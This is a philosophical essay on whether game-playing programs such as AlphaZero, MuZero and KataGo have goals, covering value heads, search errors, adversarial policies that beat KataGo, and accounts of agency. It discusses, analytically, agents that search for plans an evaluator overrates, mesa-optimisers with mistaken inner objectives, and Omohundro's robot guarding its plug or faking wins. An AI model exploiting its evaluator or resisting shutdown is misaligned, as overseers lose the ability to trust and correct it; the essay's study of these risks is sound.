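I think the score is partly a prediction and partly a goal, because *v* combines the probabilities of each result, which are like beliefs, with weights on those results, which are like desires. Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which Miłosz and colleagues combine into one score by counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose one move leads to a win 20% of the time, a draw 70% and a loss 10%, while another leads to a win 50% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 40%. Both score 0.55. A player who needs a win to take the tournament should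 count a draw as 0, which makes the scores 0.20 and 0.50. A player who needs only a draw should count it as 1, which makes them 0.90 and 0.60. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, and only the weight on a draw changes. Game results can show that the probabilities were wrong, but they can't show that a draw is worth half a win.

AlphaZero's evaluation is a single number that combines how likely each result is with how much each result is worth. Its designers set those values in the training target, scoring a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go and predicted the probability of winning. With only two possible results, any values that put a win above a loss rank the moves in the same order, so the choice of values is easy to miss.

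Levine describes active inference, a way of modelling agents that makes the distinction between goals and predictions look less sharp. In active inference, a goal is itself a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. For example, a person who "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. AlphaZero's forecast isn't a goal in this sense, because AlphaZero takes advantage of an opponent's blunder and revises the forecast. A program that acted to make its forecasts come true would have a reason to ignore the blunder if it had predicted a 10% chance of winning.

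### Swapping the scorer

One way to locate the goal is to imagine keeping the search but replacing the scorer, and ask what the system would then pursue. If an engineer reversed both AlphaZero's value head and its scores for finished games, the program would start trying to lose, because nothing in the search procedure itself favors winning.

If only AlphaZero's value head were reversed, the program would steer towards bad positions for most of the game, but it would still play a checkmate within reach because the rules would score that as a win. AlphaZero's goal is in both the value head and the rules' scoring of finished games, and which one controls the move depends on how close the end is. MuZero would not have this conflict, since its value head scores finished games too.

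The swap would also leave the policy output in place, and that output was trained to imitate a search for wins. With only a few passes per move, the program would still play many good moves because the policy output favors them, so the test works properly only with a lot of search.

A bigger problem is that changing a belief also changes behaviour. Someone who wants coffee and wrongly believes a café has moved to the next street will walk there, and so will someone who just wants to visit that street. But when they arrive, the first person will find no café and look elsewhere, while the second will be satisfied.

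We can run the same test on AlphaZero by letting it keep training after the swap. If the engineer reversed only the value head, its forecasts would no longer match real results, and training would gradually undo the change. But if the engineer changed the score for a draw from 0 to +1, training would preserve the change, and the program would get better at getting draws. This suggests that the value head holds something like a belief about results, and that the numbers assigned to the results are the closest thing AlphaZero has to a desire. Those numbers are in the code that scores finished games, not in the network.

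### How search magnifies the scorer's errors

A program that picks the highest-scoring move tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose ten moves are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The chance that at least one move scores 0.6 is 1,023 in 1,024, and the program will then choose a move that is worth less than its score. Adding more such moves makes an overestimate more likely without improving the choice.

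Deeper search can even make the choice worse. The computer scientist Dana Nau showed around 1980 that this happens with minimax in some game trees, which he called pathological. Suppose every position offers two moves and the scorer misjudges who is winning in 10% of positions, independently. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent is winning. A program that looks one move ahead will wrongly rate the position as won if it misjudges either of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In a won position with a single winning move, it goes wrong only if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If every won position in the game has just one winning move, the error rate for won positions rises from 10% with no search to 17% at two moves deep and 27% at four.

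Chess engines usually play better when they search deeper, because the assumptions of this calculation don't hold in chess. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so the scorer's errors are not independent, and a deep search reaches some finished games, where there is no error. Silver and colleagues also point out that minimax carries the biggest errors to the top of the tree, whereas AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel out.

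A learned model adds errors of its own. Guei and colleagues gave MuZero different amounts of search in five games. With more search, its play improved in Go and Gomoku, stayed the same in Pong, which is easy to master, and got worse in the video games Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of passes per move. They suggest that errors in the model accumulate until they harm the search. Their networks were small, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found no such decline in Go even when their MuZero searched about 100 times as long per move as in training.

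In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on Breakout and two simple control tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. They ranked short sequences of actions by how likely each agent was to take them, and found that the model predicted the value of less likely sequences less accurately. They also tested the model in a search that chose actions without guidance from the policy output. This search failed completely in Breakout and the landing task. In the balancing task it worked to some degree, but much less well than with a perfect model. They conclude that the policy output keeps MuZero's search in regions where its model is accurate. If so, MuZero's good results depend on not looking everywhere for a high score.

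Errors can also feed back into training, because AlphaZero learns from games its own search produces. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero's moves with exact solutions to two small games, Connect Four and Chomp. The program learned to play both well but did not reliably find the perfect moves.

### Odd strategies that beat Go programs

The clearest examples of a strong program with a badly wrong score come from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning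 at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% when it used ten million. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to beat a leading KataGo bot without a computer's help, even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

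KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against new ones. One new adversary won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024 that made 65,536 visits per move. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new adversary still won 81% of games against the resulting network at 512 visits. Replacing the usual type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, did not help either. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong Go programs with the same weakness.

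The weakness apparently still exists. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a live stream that people could now beat the best programs by playing as if they were hopeless at the game, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Conventional play is far less effective. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, against KataGo, which had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He still lost the first game badly before winning the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

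### Searching for highly rated plans

In the Go experiments, an opponent found the scorer's errors. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent designed to find plans that an evaluator rates highly would look for such errors itself. Any evaluator will overrate some plans, and a powerful search over a large enough set of plans will find them. Making the agent more capable worsens the problem, because the agent gets better at finding plans the evaluator overrates. Turner concluded that we should not build agents like this.

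He contrasted two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to care about working hard, and the other about how highly the mother would rate his behaviour. The second child therefore has a reason to look for ways to impress her without doing the work. The two may behave identically until the second child finds a way to fool her.

Turner argues that an agent can use ratings without aiming at high ratings. This answers the objection that every planner has to rate its plans somehow and so faces the same problem. For example, a person who wants to be healthy thinks about which diet would be best, but doesn't look for a diet that would trick them into thinking it was healthy, and would regard being tricked as a failure.

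The distinction seems sound to me, although a game program doesn't fit neatly on either side. AlphaZero's search rule serves only to find highly rated moves, and nothing in it treats a suspiciously high rating as a warning. The designers limit the damage from mistaken ratings by averaging the values and using the policy output to steer the search towards familiar moves. The results of He and colleagues suggest that removing such limits can ruin the search. Turner's concern applies most to systems with many more options, where unfamiliar plans are common and an evaluator has more ways to be wrong.

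### A different goal or a mistaken belief

When KataGo builds a doomed ring of stones with its score above 99%, we could say that it aims to win and wrongly believes the ring is safe. We could also say that it aims for a high score, which usually goes together with winning but doesn't here. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals, so KataGo's moves in these positions can't show which description is right.

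If the error is a mistaken belief, better information should change what the system does. KataGo mostly passes this test. Its forecast collapses once its search finds the capture, it loses less often when it searches more, and training on ring positions protects it against the attacks it trained on. Engineers could also check another of KataGo's outputs, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and has no influence on its moves. If this output also shows the doomed stones surviving, KataGo has misjudged the position in a way that doesn't depend on what it is trying to achieve.

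Omohundro's robot would fail the same test if it increased its internal count of wins without playing any chess. It could know that it had won no games, and being reminded of this would not change its behavior. That robot would have a different goal from the one its designers intended.

MuZero is harder to classify. Suppose its value head scored a certain kind of lost position as a win, and kept doing so after the game had ended. AlphaZero could catch such an error by searching to the end of the game, where the rules would score it as a loss. MuZero's search scores finished games with the value head too, so it would still find a win however far it went. Training on real results would correct the score, which is a good reason to call it a mistaken belief. But once training has stopped, MuZero can lose the same way in every game without the score changing.

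## Stored answers versus search at the moment of choice

Stockfish, AlphaZero and MuZero run a new search for each move. A network trained on the results of such searches can choose moves without searching and still play very well. If having a goal requires searching at the moment of choice, this network has no goal, even in games where it plays the same moves as an engine that searches.

### A definition based on structure

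*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training procedures are optimisers, because they search through possible weights for a network. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer". The term describes the algorithm that the whole network runs, not a small agent inside it. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't make its network a learned optimiser, because programmers wrote that search.

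"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure because every object could be assigned an objective based on its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search that produced this result was done by the cap's designer, not by the cap. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring an objective from behaviour, could always find one for the cap, such as "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". We can't use an objective like this to predict what the cap will do next.

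Structure also matters because the objective inside a system may differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might come to represent the objective "reach a door" or "reach something red", and it would behave the same way in training with either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it would go to different places depending on which objective it had. The reward can't correct the agent once training ends, because its behaviour then depends on the objective inside it.

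### Reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares the tic-tac-toe table mentioned earlier with a player that finds the same moves by minimax. The two play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses.

Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the middle-left square and the centre, and X is to move. With best play afterwards, X's options come out as follows:

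| X's move | Usual rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | X wins at once | X loses at once |
| Middle right | Draw | X loses |
| Any bottom square | X loses | Draw |

The table player takes the top-right square under both rules and loses under the reversed one. The minimax player searches the remaining moves again and picks a bottom square. Middle right completes no row, but it still loses because O can answer at the bottom left and X will eventually have to fill the top-right square. Swapping the table's wins and losses would leave middle right marked as a draw, so someone has to redo the search to correct the table.

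However, the minimax player adapts only if it is given the new rule. Shah's version takes the rules as input along with the position. If a programmer had instead written the usual rule into the code that scores finished games, and the players agreed to reverse it without changing that code, the minimax player would also take the top-right square and lose. Someone who knew the new rule could also compute a new table. The table would need thousands of changes and the minimax player only one, but in both cases the new rule has to come from outside the program.

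Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran into this problem with a chess variant called Horde. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate. Stockfish has no such objective and could not play Horde, so they had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants.

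They also entered a network that does no search, which they had trained to copy Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess. About 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, but it came last in a tournament against five of Fairy-Stockfish's weakest settings. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, even though only Black's objective had changed. This is weak evidence that it adapted to the new objective, since capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, and Black has a slight advantage in Horde. The network also had no input for the new rule. It still won some games using what it had learned from ordinary chess, whereas the searching engine was useless without the new objective.

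### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* names the two ways of choosing. Direct optimisation computes an answer to the problem at hand, as minimax does. Amortised optimisation trains a function on a large set of solved problems to map problems to solutions, then applies it to new ones. The word comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses.

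In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to score every legal move in about 530 million chess positions. At 50 milliseconds a move, this would take about 24 years if done one move at a time, or about 1.5 seconds per position. A network trained on those scores would have to choose roughly 500 million moves to save as much search time as went into its training data, not counting the computation needed to train and run it.

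A lookup table is the simplest kind of stored answer, but a network can generalise to positions it has never seen. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95% of their test puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data. "Stored" here means that the work of finding good moves happened before the game, not that the network has a record of each position.

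With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best answer to a given problem, while an amortised one would find the best guess that its training data support. That guess may be poor if the data contain nothing similar. Millidge concludes that a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised one will probably stay close to what worked in training. This difference matters for arguments about dangerous AI. Omohundro's robot can work out that it should guard its plug even if it has never done anything similar, whereas a purely amortised system would do so only if its training happened to generalise that way.

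Most strong game programs combine stored answers with search. AlphaZero's policy and value outputs are amortised, and they guide a direct search whose results then train them. People also do both. According to the research Millidge describes, we act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or we are distracted, and plan when it is new and we have the energy.

### How well networks play without search

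Elo ratings can measure how well a chess program plays from stored answers. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. The table compares playing the policy output's top-ranked move, scoring every legal move and playing the best, and running a tree search with 400 passes.

| Network | Policy output alone | Scoring each legal move | 400 search passes |
|---|---|---|---|
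| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 2024 | – | 2,299 | – |
| Leela, Chessformer network, 2026 | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

The first three rows come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The last comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which anchors its ratings to the 2024 network's 2,299. The Chessformer network beats that rating with a single evaluation per move, using about one fifty-sixth of the computation. When it scores each legal move, it plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 search passes. In August 2026 Miłosz and colleagues added about 17 points to the 2,374 through further training.

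The 2024 network became famous for a higher rating, 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence for any of these networks, because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess. The only other result they found against a person is in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), where the Chessformer network beat a player rated above 2,100 by 5–0.

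The 2024 network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, and its input did not include its earlier moves. It could start on one checkmate, switch to another and end up with a draw, much as Samuel's checkers program moved aimlessly from one winning position to another. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, which does search, choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99%, so their "searchless" player relied on search to finish some games.

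Search still makes play much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network's rating rose from 1,658 with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, on the paper's own scale. The advantage of search is clearest in long forced sequences. Miłosz and colleagues found that the Chessformer network, playing without search, solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move but only 58% of those with a checkmate in five.

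Strong play is therefore poor evidence that a system searches when it chooses. Training could still have produced some form of search inside the network, and there is evidence that one Leela network looks ahead internally. Millidge thinks today's networks are badly suited to powerful internal search, since they pass information through a fixed number of layers and can't go back to repeat a step. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) adds that such a network would have to learn its evaluation function again in every layer that used it. But it also notes that a short search program can replace a very long list of answers, which might make search easier for training to find.

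The effect of depth is consistent with both stored answers and search. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of small networks while holding the number of weights fixed. The networks solved 55% of puzzles with two layers, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. Extra layers would help a network that was working through moves step by step, but they also help with many tasks that involve no search.

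### Objections to the definition

Hubinger and colleagues, like MIRI, use humans and evolution as their main illustration of mesa-optimisation, but Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people clearly don't meet the 2019 definition, because most of the optimising we do is implicit. Someone who walks to work and chats with a colleague is not comparing plans against an objective written somewhere in the brain.

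People sometimes compare plans, for instance when choosing a career or organising a robbery, and those occasions can matter more than all their routine activities, such as walking and chatting. So people seem to search often enough to meet the definition's search requirement. It is less clear whether any part of the brain explicitly represents the objective, which the definition also requires.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* discusses a harder case, a guided missile. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. If so, it has no goal under the 2019 definition, even though it steers towards a real object, which Stockfish never does. A definition that attributes a goal to Stockfish but not to the missile is incomplete if we care about what a system will do to the world.

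The maze example has a similar weakness. An agent that only had a stored habit of approaching red things would also walk past the blue doors, so a system can learn the wrong aim without searching. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is either enough or necessary.

The definition also covers systems that nobody would worry about. Language models can learn to fit a straight line to points given in their input, and Millidge suggests that they may do so by running a small optimisation procedure internally. If so, they contain a search whose objective is to make the errors small. But the options are only slopes and intercepts, and a better line does nothing to keep the system running. Shah gives the example of an agent that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter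 A. It meets the definition, but we wouldn't normally call its objective a goal.

A further objection is that search is a matter of degree. NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring it in bits. Picking one option out of 2ᴺ takes N bits of optimisation, which can come from stored knowledge, search or both. Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves, so choosing one takes five bits. If a policy network narrows the choice to four moves and a tree search picks one of the four, three bits came from stored knowledge and two from search. An engineer can change that split by adjusting the search budget, and no particular budget marks the point where the program acquires a goal.

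The term "without search" is imprecise. Scoring the position after every legal move and playing the best move is a search one move deep. TD-Gammon chose its moves this way. The distinction between stored answers and search is even less clear in language models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* compares models that guide a separate tree search with models trained to write out a search tree as text. A model that writes out its search can use the results of one step in the next, so its fixed number of layers no longer limits how far it can look ahead.

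### Search that accepts any objective

Defenders of the idea reply that the search that matters is general. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, describes it as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals or problems and returns a plan that does well on it. People are remarkably good at this. His example is a colleague whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and resolving neighbours' complaints about a party.

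General search can use constraints to rule out most possible plans without considering complete plans one by one. Someone planning a grocery trip might start with the tightest constraint, a free hour in the calendar. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the trip should come at the end of the day, and then any shop near the route will do. johnswentworth also counts stored solutions to common subproblems as part of search, because they mainly speed it up.

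This answers several of the objections. The line-fitting procedure can only fit lines, and the guided missile's formula can only steer towards a target, so neither is general. People qualify even though much of what they do is habit. This also explains what was special about Shah's minimax player, which could take a new winning rule as an input. NicholasKees and janus call this property retargetability, and consider general-purpose search the most concerning kind of internal optimisation. They expect it to be useful even to a system trained for a single task, because breaking a problem down creates smaller targets. For example, a chess player trying to win may first need to work out how to trap a queen.

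Readers of johnswentworth's essay pointed out that some formulas also fit the description. The standard formula for fitting a line, for example, accepts many different problems and returns the best solution to each without weighing any alternatives. One reader therefore suggested reserving the word "search" for processes that generate and evaluate options, even if a skilled searcher needs to consider only one. That seems a better use of the word. For safety, though, how many kinds of problem a system can solve matters more than whether it solves them by comparing options.

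There is some reason to expect capable systems to use general search. As Soares's argument about long tasks implies, stored answers don't cover new situations, and training on varied tasks rewards methods that work across tasks. Chess networks are a poor test of this because they always play the same game with the same objective, where a large stock of good habits helps a lot.

But general search also makes it harder to tell whose goal a system is pursuing. Like AlphaZero's search without its scorer, general search can't rank outcomes until something supplies an objective. A user might supply a new objective with each request, or another part of the system might supply the same one every day, which would let the system pursue it through situations that nobody foresaw. The search would be the same in both cases, so we would have to look at where the objective comes from.

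## What philosophers count as an agent, applied to a chess program

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters where a system's objective comes from. Some ask only how well people can predict the system by treating it as if it had aims. Others ask how the system learned, whether beliefs and desires cause its behavior, or whether it is alive. A chess program with a learned evaluation function easily meets some of these criteria but fails others.

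### Predicting a program by what it wants

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances an opponent might take to try to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance would trace electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious. One taking the design stance would follow the program's instructions and assume nothing breaks down. One taking the intentional stance would assume the computer has certain information and goals, then work out the most rational move. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was the intentional stance. He called anything that people can explain and predict this way an intentional system.

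Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of a computer that will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want that. By Shannon's piece values, the capture gains 3 points and later loses 5, so a program that searches far enough will score it at −2. An opponent can predict the refusal without seeing the code or calculating the score. But the prediction depends on ascribing the right information to the computer. A player who is bad at spotting knight moves might expect the computer to exploit this weakness, but an ordinary engine won't, because it scores a position the same way whoever is playing.

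In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer works, and set aside whether the computer really has them. Ten years later he argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He reasoned that whether a predictive strategy succeeds is an objective matter. If some people's lives followed their horoscopes, that would be a fact about those people, even though nobody could discover it without using astrology. As far as we know there are no such people, but the intentional stance works on human beings almost all the time, and on chess computers too. On this view, a strong chess program really has beliefs and desires, and nothing further about its internal workings could show otherwise.

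Dennett also reported what one chess programmer said about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no rule or score for bringing the queen out early, and the habit emerged from other parts working together. Shannon, by contrast, gave the king an explicit value of 200 points, which an engineer could find in the code and change. Both the remark and the king's value support good predictions. By Dennett's test, both programs have a desire, so passing the test does not show that a system represents an objective.

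Critics object that the test lets in far too much. Dennett applies the intentional stance to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He also applies it to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. If lightning wants things, learning that a chess program does too is not very informative. The requirement that the strategy predict behavior "voluminously" presumably helps to exclude lightning, since the strategy yields only one or two predictions about it, but the requirement sets no clear threshold.

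The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a better answer in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). His "unity condition" allows us to explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers all of the behaviour, so adding a desire for food explains nothing. A desire for food can explain the behaviour of an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, if the only thing linking these episodes is that the animal could do something to get food, and did it. A thermostat is like the sea creature, because "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" leaves nothing for a desire to explain.

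A chess program is more like the hungry animal. It may give checkmate with a rook along the back row in one game and with a knight in the corner in another. It may give away its queen in a third, and spend twenty moves advancing a pawn to promote it in a fourth. The positions have no arrangement of pieces in common, and the moves have no common direction or distance, but all the moves lead towards checkmate. Bennett's condition also allows for mistakes, since it requires only that the situation resemble ones in which the action would have worked. KataGo's rings of stones that will be captured look much like safe ones, so we can still say that it tries to win despite its losses to the adversary.

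Bennett uses the same condition to decide what a system wants. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to believe a leopard is near, or may only want them to climb a tree. We can ascribe the richer desire only if the monkey behaves in a way that the simpler one doesn't explain. For an ordinary engine, the simpler desire is to reach positions the rules score as won, and the richer one is to win games in the sense that Omohundro's robot wants to. Nothing an engine does on the board requires the richer description. So even if we accept Dennett's view that the engine has desires, we have no grounds for ascribing the desire that would make it resist being unplugged.

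### Learning what a move is good for

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that prediction was not enough, because it leaves out why a system's internal states have the effects they do. His standard case is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and learning connects that state to pecking. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the view as three conditions:

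1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

When all three conditions hold, Dretske says that the state represents the feature, and that the behaviour is an action because a thought governs it. Learning made the state a cause of the behaviour because of what the state indicates. An engineer did this in a thermostat, and evolution did it in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so Dretske counts neither the thermostat nor the plant as an agent.

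Shannon's design fails this test because Shannon chose the nine-point penalty for losing a queen. AlphaZero seems to pass. During training, its network's internal activity came to track features of the position, and training linked this activity to particular moves because those features correlated with winning or losing.

Butlin, however, thinks the test is too easy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it developed a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas, and the pattern came to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue anything, since the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

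Butlin proposes that an agent must also learn to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to. He calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and finds it in reinforcement learning but not in supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the correct output. One of his main examples is Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference rule behind TD-Gammon. It keeps a score *Q* for each action in each state, and after every action it shifts that score towards

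reward now + *γ* × (*Q* of the best action in the next state),

where *γ* is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for a little less. Take a simplified game that gives points for captures. In some position, one move wins a pawn for 1 point, with nothing to follow. A quiet move wins nothing at once but allows a capture worth 5 points on the next turn. Let all scores start at 0, let each update go halfway, and let *γ* be 0.9.

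The first time the system plays the quiet move and then the capture, the capture's score rises from 0 to 2.5. The second time it plays the quiet move, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the quiet move's score rises to about 1.1, which is already more than taking the pawn can ever score. The system now prefers the quiet move because of the capture it makes possible, even though nobody told it that move was correct.

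By this criterion, a chess program that searches with rules and scores supplied by its programmers, as Shannon's design does, is not an agent however far ahead it looks, because it learned neither the rules nor the scores. Butlin says that such planners have little autonomy. A Q-learning program would count as an agent even if it only looked up the move with the highest score. Search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for minimal agency on Butlin's account.

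AlphaZero is a harder case because its training formula looks supervised, moving the value head towards the game's result and the policy output towards the search's visit counts. But in self-play AlphaZero's own moves affect which positions come next, and the feedback comes from the result of the whole game. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a simple method in which a system plays many episodes to the end, averages the rewards that followed each action, and shifts towards the actions with higher averages. AlphaZero's training is a more elaborate version of this method, so it should count too. AlphaZero would also remain an agent after training stops, because Butlin holds that agency depends on how the system came to produce its outputs, not on whether it is still learning.

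In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Tim Räz (2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that agents need control over what they do, that control requires the mechanism behind an action to belong to the agent, and that a system can only come to own a mechanism by learning it. In his example game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a simple learning program must block the way. The program starts with no connection between the arrows and the moves, and acquires one through rewards for successful blocks. If the designers had wired in the connection, the program might have played equally well, but the designers would have been in control.

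Bennett says that an animal's wants depend on how it behaves, and would behave, in various environments, not on its origins. He was criticising Dennett, who had tied an animal's beliefs and desires to what evolution designed it to do. People ascribed thoughts and wants to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. The objection also applies to tying wants to learning.

Butlin replies that accounts based only on what happens at the moment of choice can't distinguish AlexNet from DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning. Neither does much reasoning before producing an output, yet DQN presses a button because of where that tends to lead, while AlexNet gives a label because it fits the picture. This is a good reason to care about training, but it is less clear that training is part of having a goal, rather than our best evidence of what a system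 will do.

### A network that learned by copying a searcher

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to reproduce Stockfish's scores is a nearly perfect test of this disagreement. It learned entirely by supervision, but like Q-learning, it estimates how well the game is likely to turn out after each move in each position. We can therefore imagine two networks that give identical scores and play identical moves, though one learned from its own games and the other from Stockfish's scores.

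Dennett's test counts both the searcher and its copy as having beliefs and desires. Butlin considers the general case of a system that learns by supervision to mimic an agent, and concludes that it isn't one. The moves were in the training data because of what they lead to, but the copying process did not depend on this. It would have worked the same way if the scores had measured how pretty each move looked. On this view, copying the searcher does not make the copy an agent. Butlin also accepts that "swampman", a hypothetical exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, because it has never learned anything.

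One defence of inheritance is that human players borrow a lot too. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* notes that Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis for it, but that Kasparov also benefited from an enormous amount of earlier exploration, passed on by players, coaches and books. Someone who memorises an opening from a book without understanding it is still trying to win. An agent can therefore use copied knowledge, but this doesn't show that copying alone can make an agent, because the person wanted to win before opening the book.

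The difference in training affected how the network plays. When it turned won games into draws by switching between forced checkmates, its moves were correct by the standard of its training data, which scored all forced checkmates the same. Because it never played games out during training, it could not learn from the resulting draws. In training like AlphaZero's, aimless games that ended in draws would have lowered the scores of the positions along the way. Butlin's distinction would lead us to expect this kind of failure, since the network learned which individual moves were good but not how to finish a game.

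But an observer could discover this weakness by watching the network play, without knowing anything about its training. Further training could also gradually remove it. If the network were then trained on the results of its own games, those results would come to explain more of its moves, and on Butlin's account it would gradually become an agent. In a position where both kinds of training favour the same move, the move itself would stay the same throughout.

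The verdict also conflicts with the definition of a learned optimiser. Suppose the network had learned to work through future moves internally to match Stockfish's scores. Hubinger and colleagues would then have reason to call it an optimiser, because it searches. Butlin says that a language model that considers possible later words only to predict the next word better would not be an agent in doing so, because it isn't trying to influence what comes afterwards. By the same reasoning, a chess network that looked ahead only to get the present score right would be searching without acting for the sake of anything.

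These two views answer different questions. One is whether the network can find a new route to a win, which depends heavily on whether it looks ahead. The other is whether it has any tendency to bring about a win over a whole game, which depends more on what its training rewarded. A dangerous system of the kind Omohundro describes would need both that ability and that tendency.

### Acting for a reason

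In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) does give search a role in a more demanding form of agency. The paper argues that systems that learn by reinforcement and search forward using a model of the environment are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons. Such a system chooses actions by representing which states they lead to and how valuable those states are, so it acts on facts that count in favour of the action, given its goals. MuZero is a clear example, since it learned both its model and its values. A program that only looks up stored scores does not represent the fact that makes a move good.

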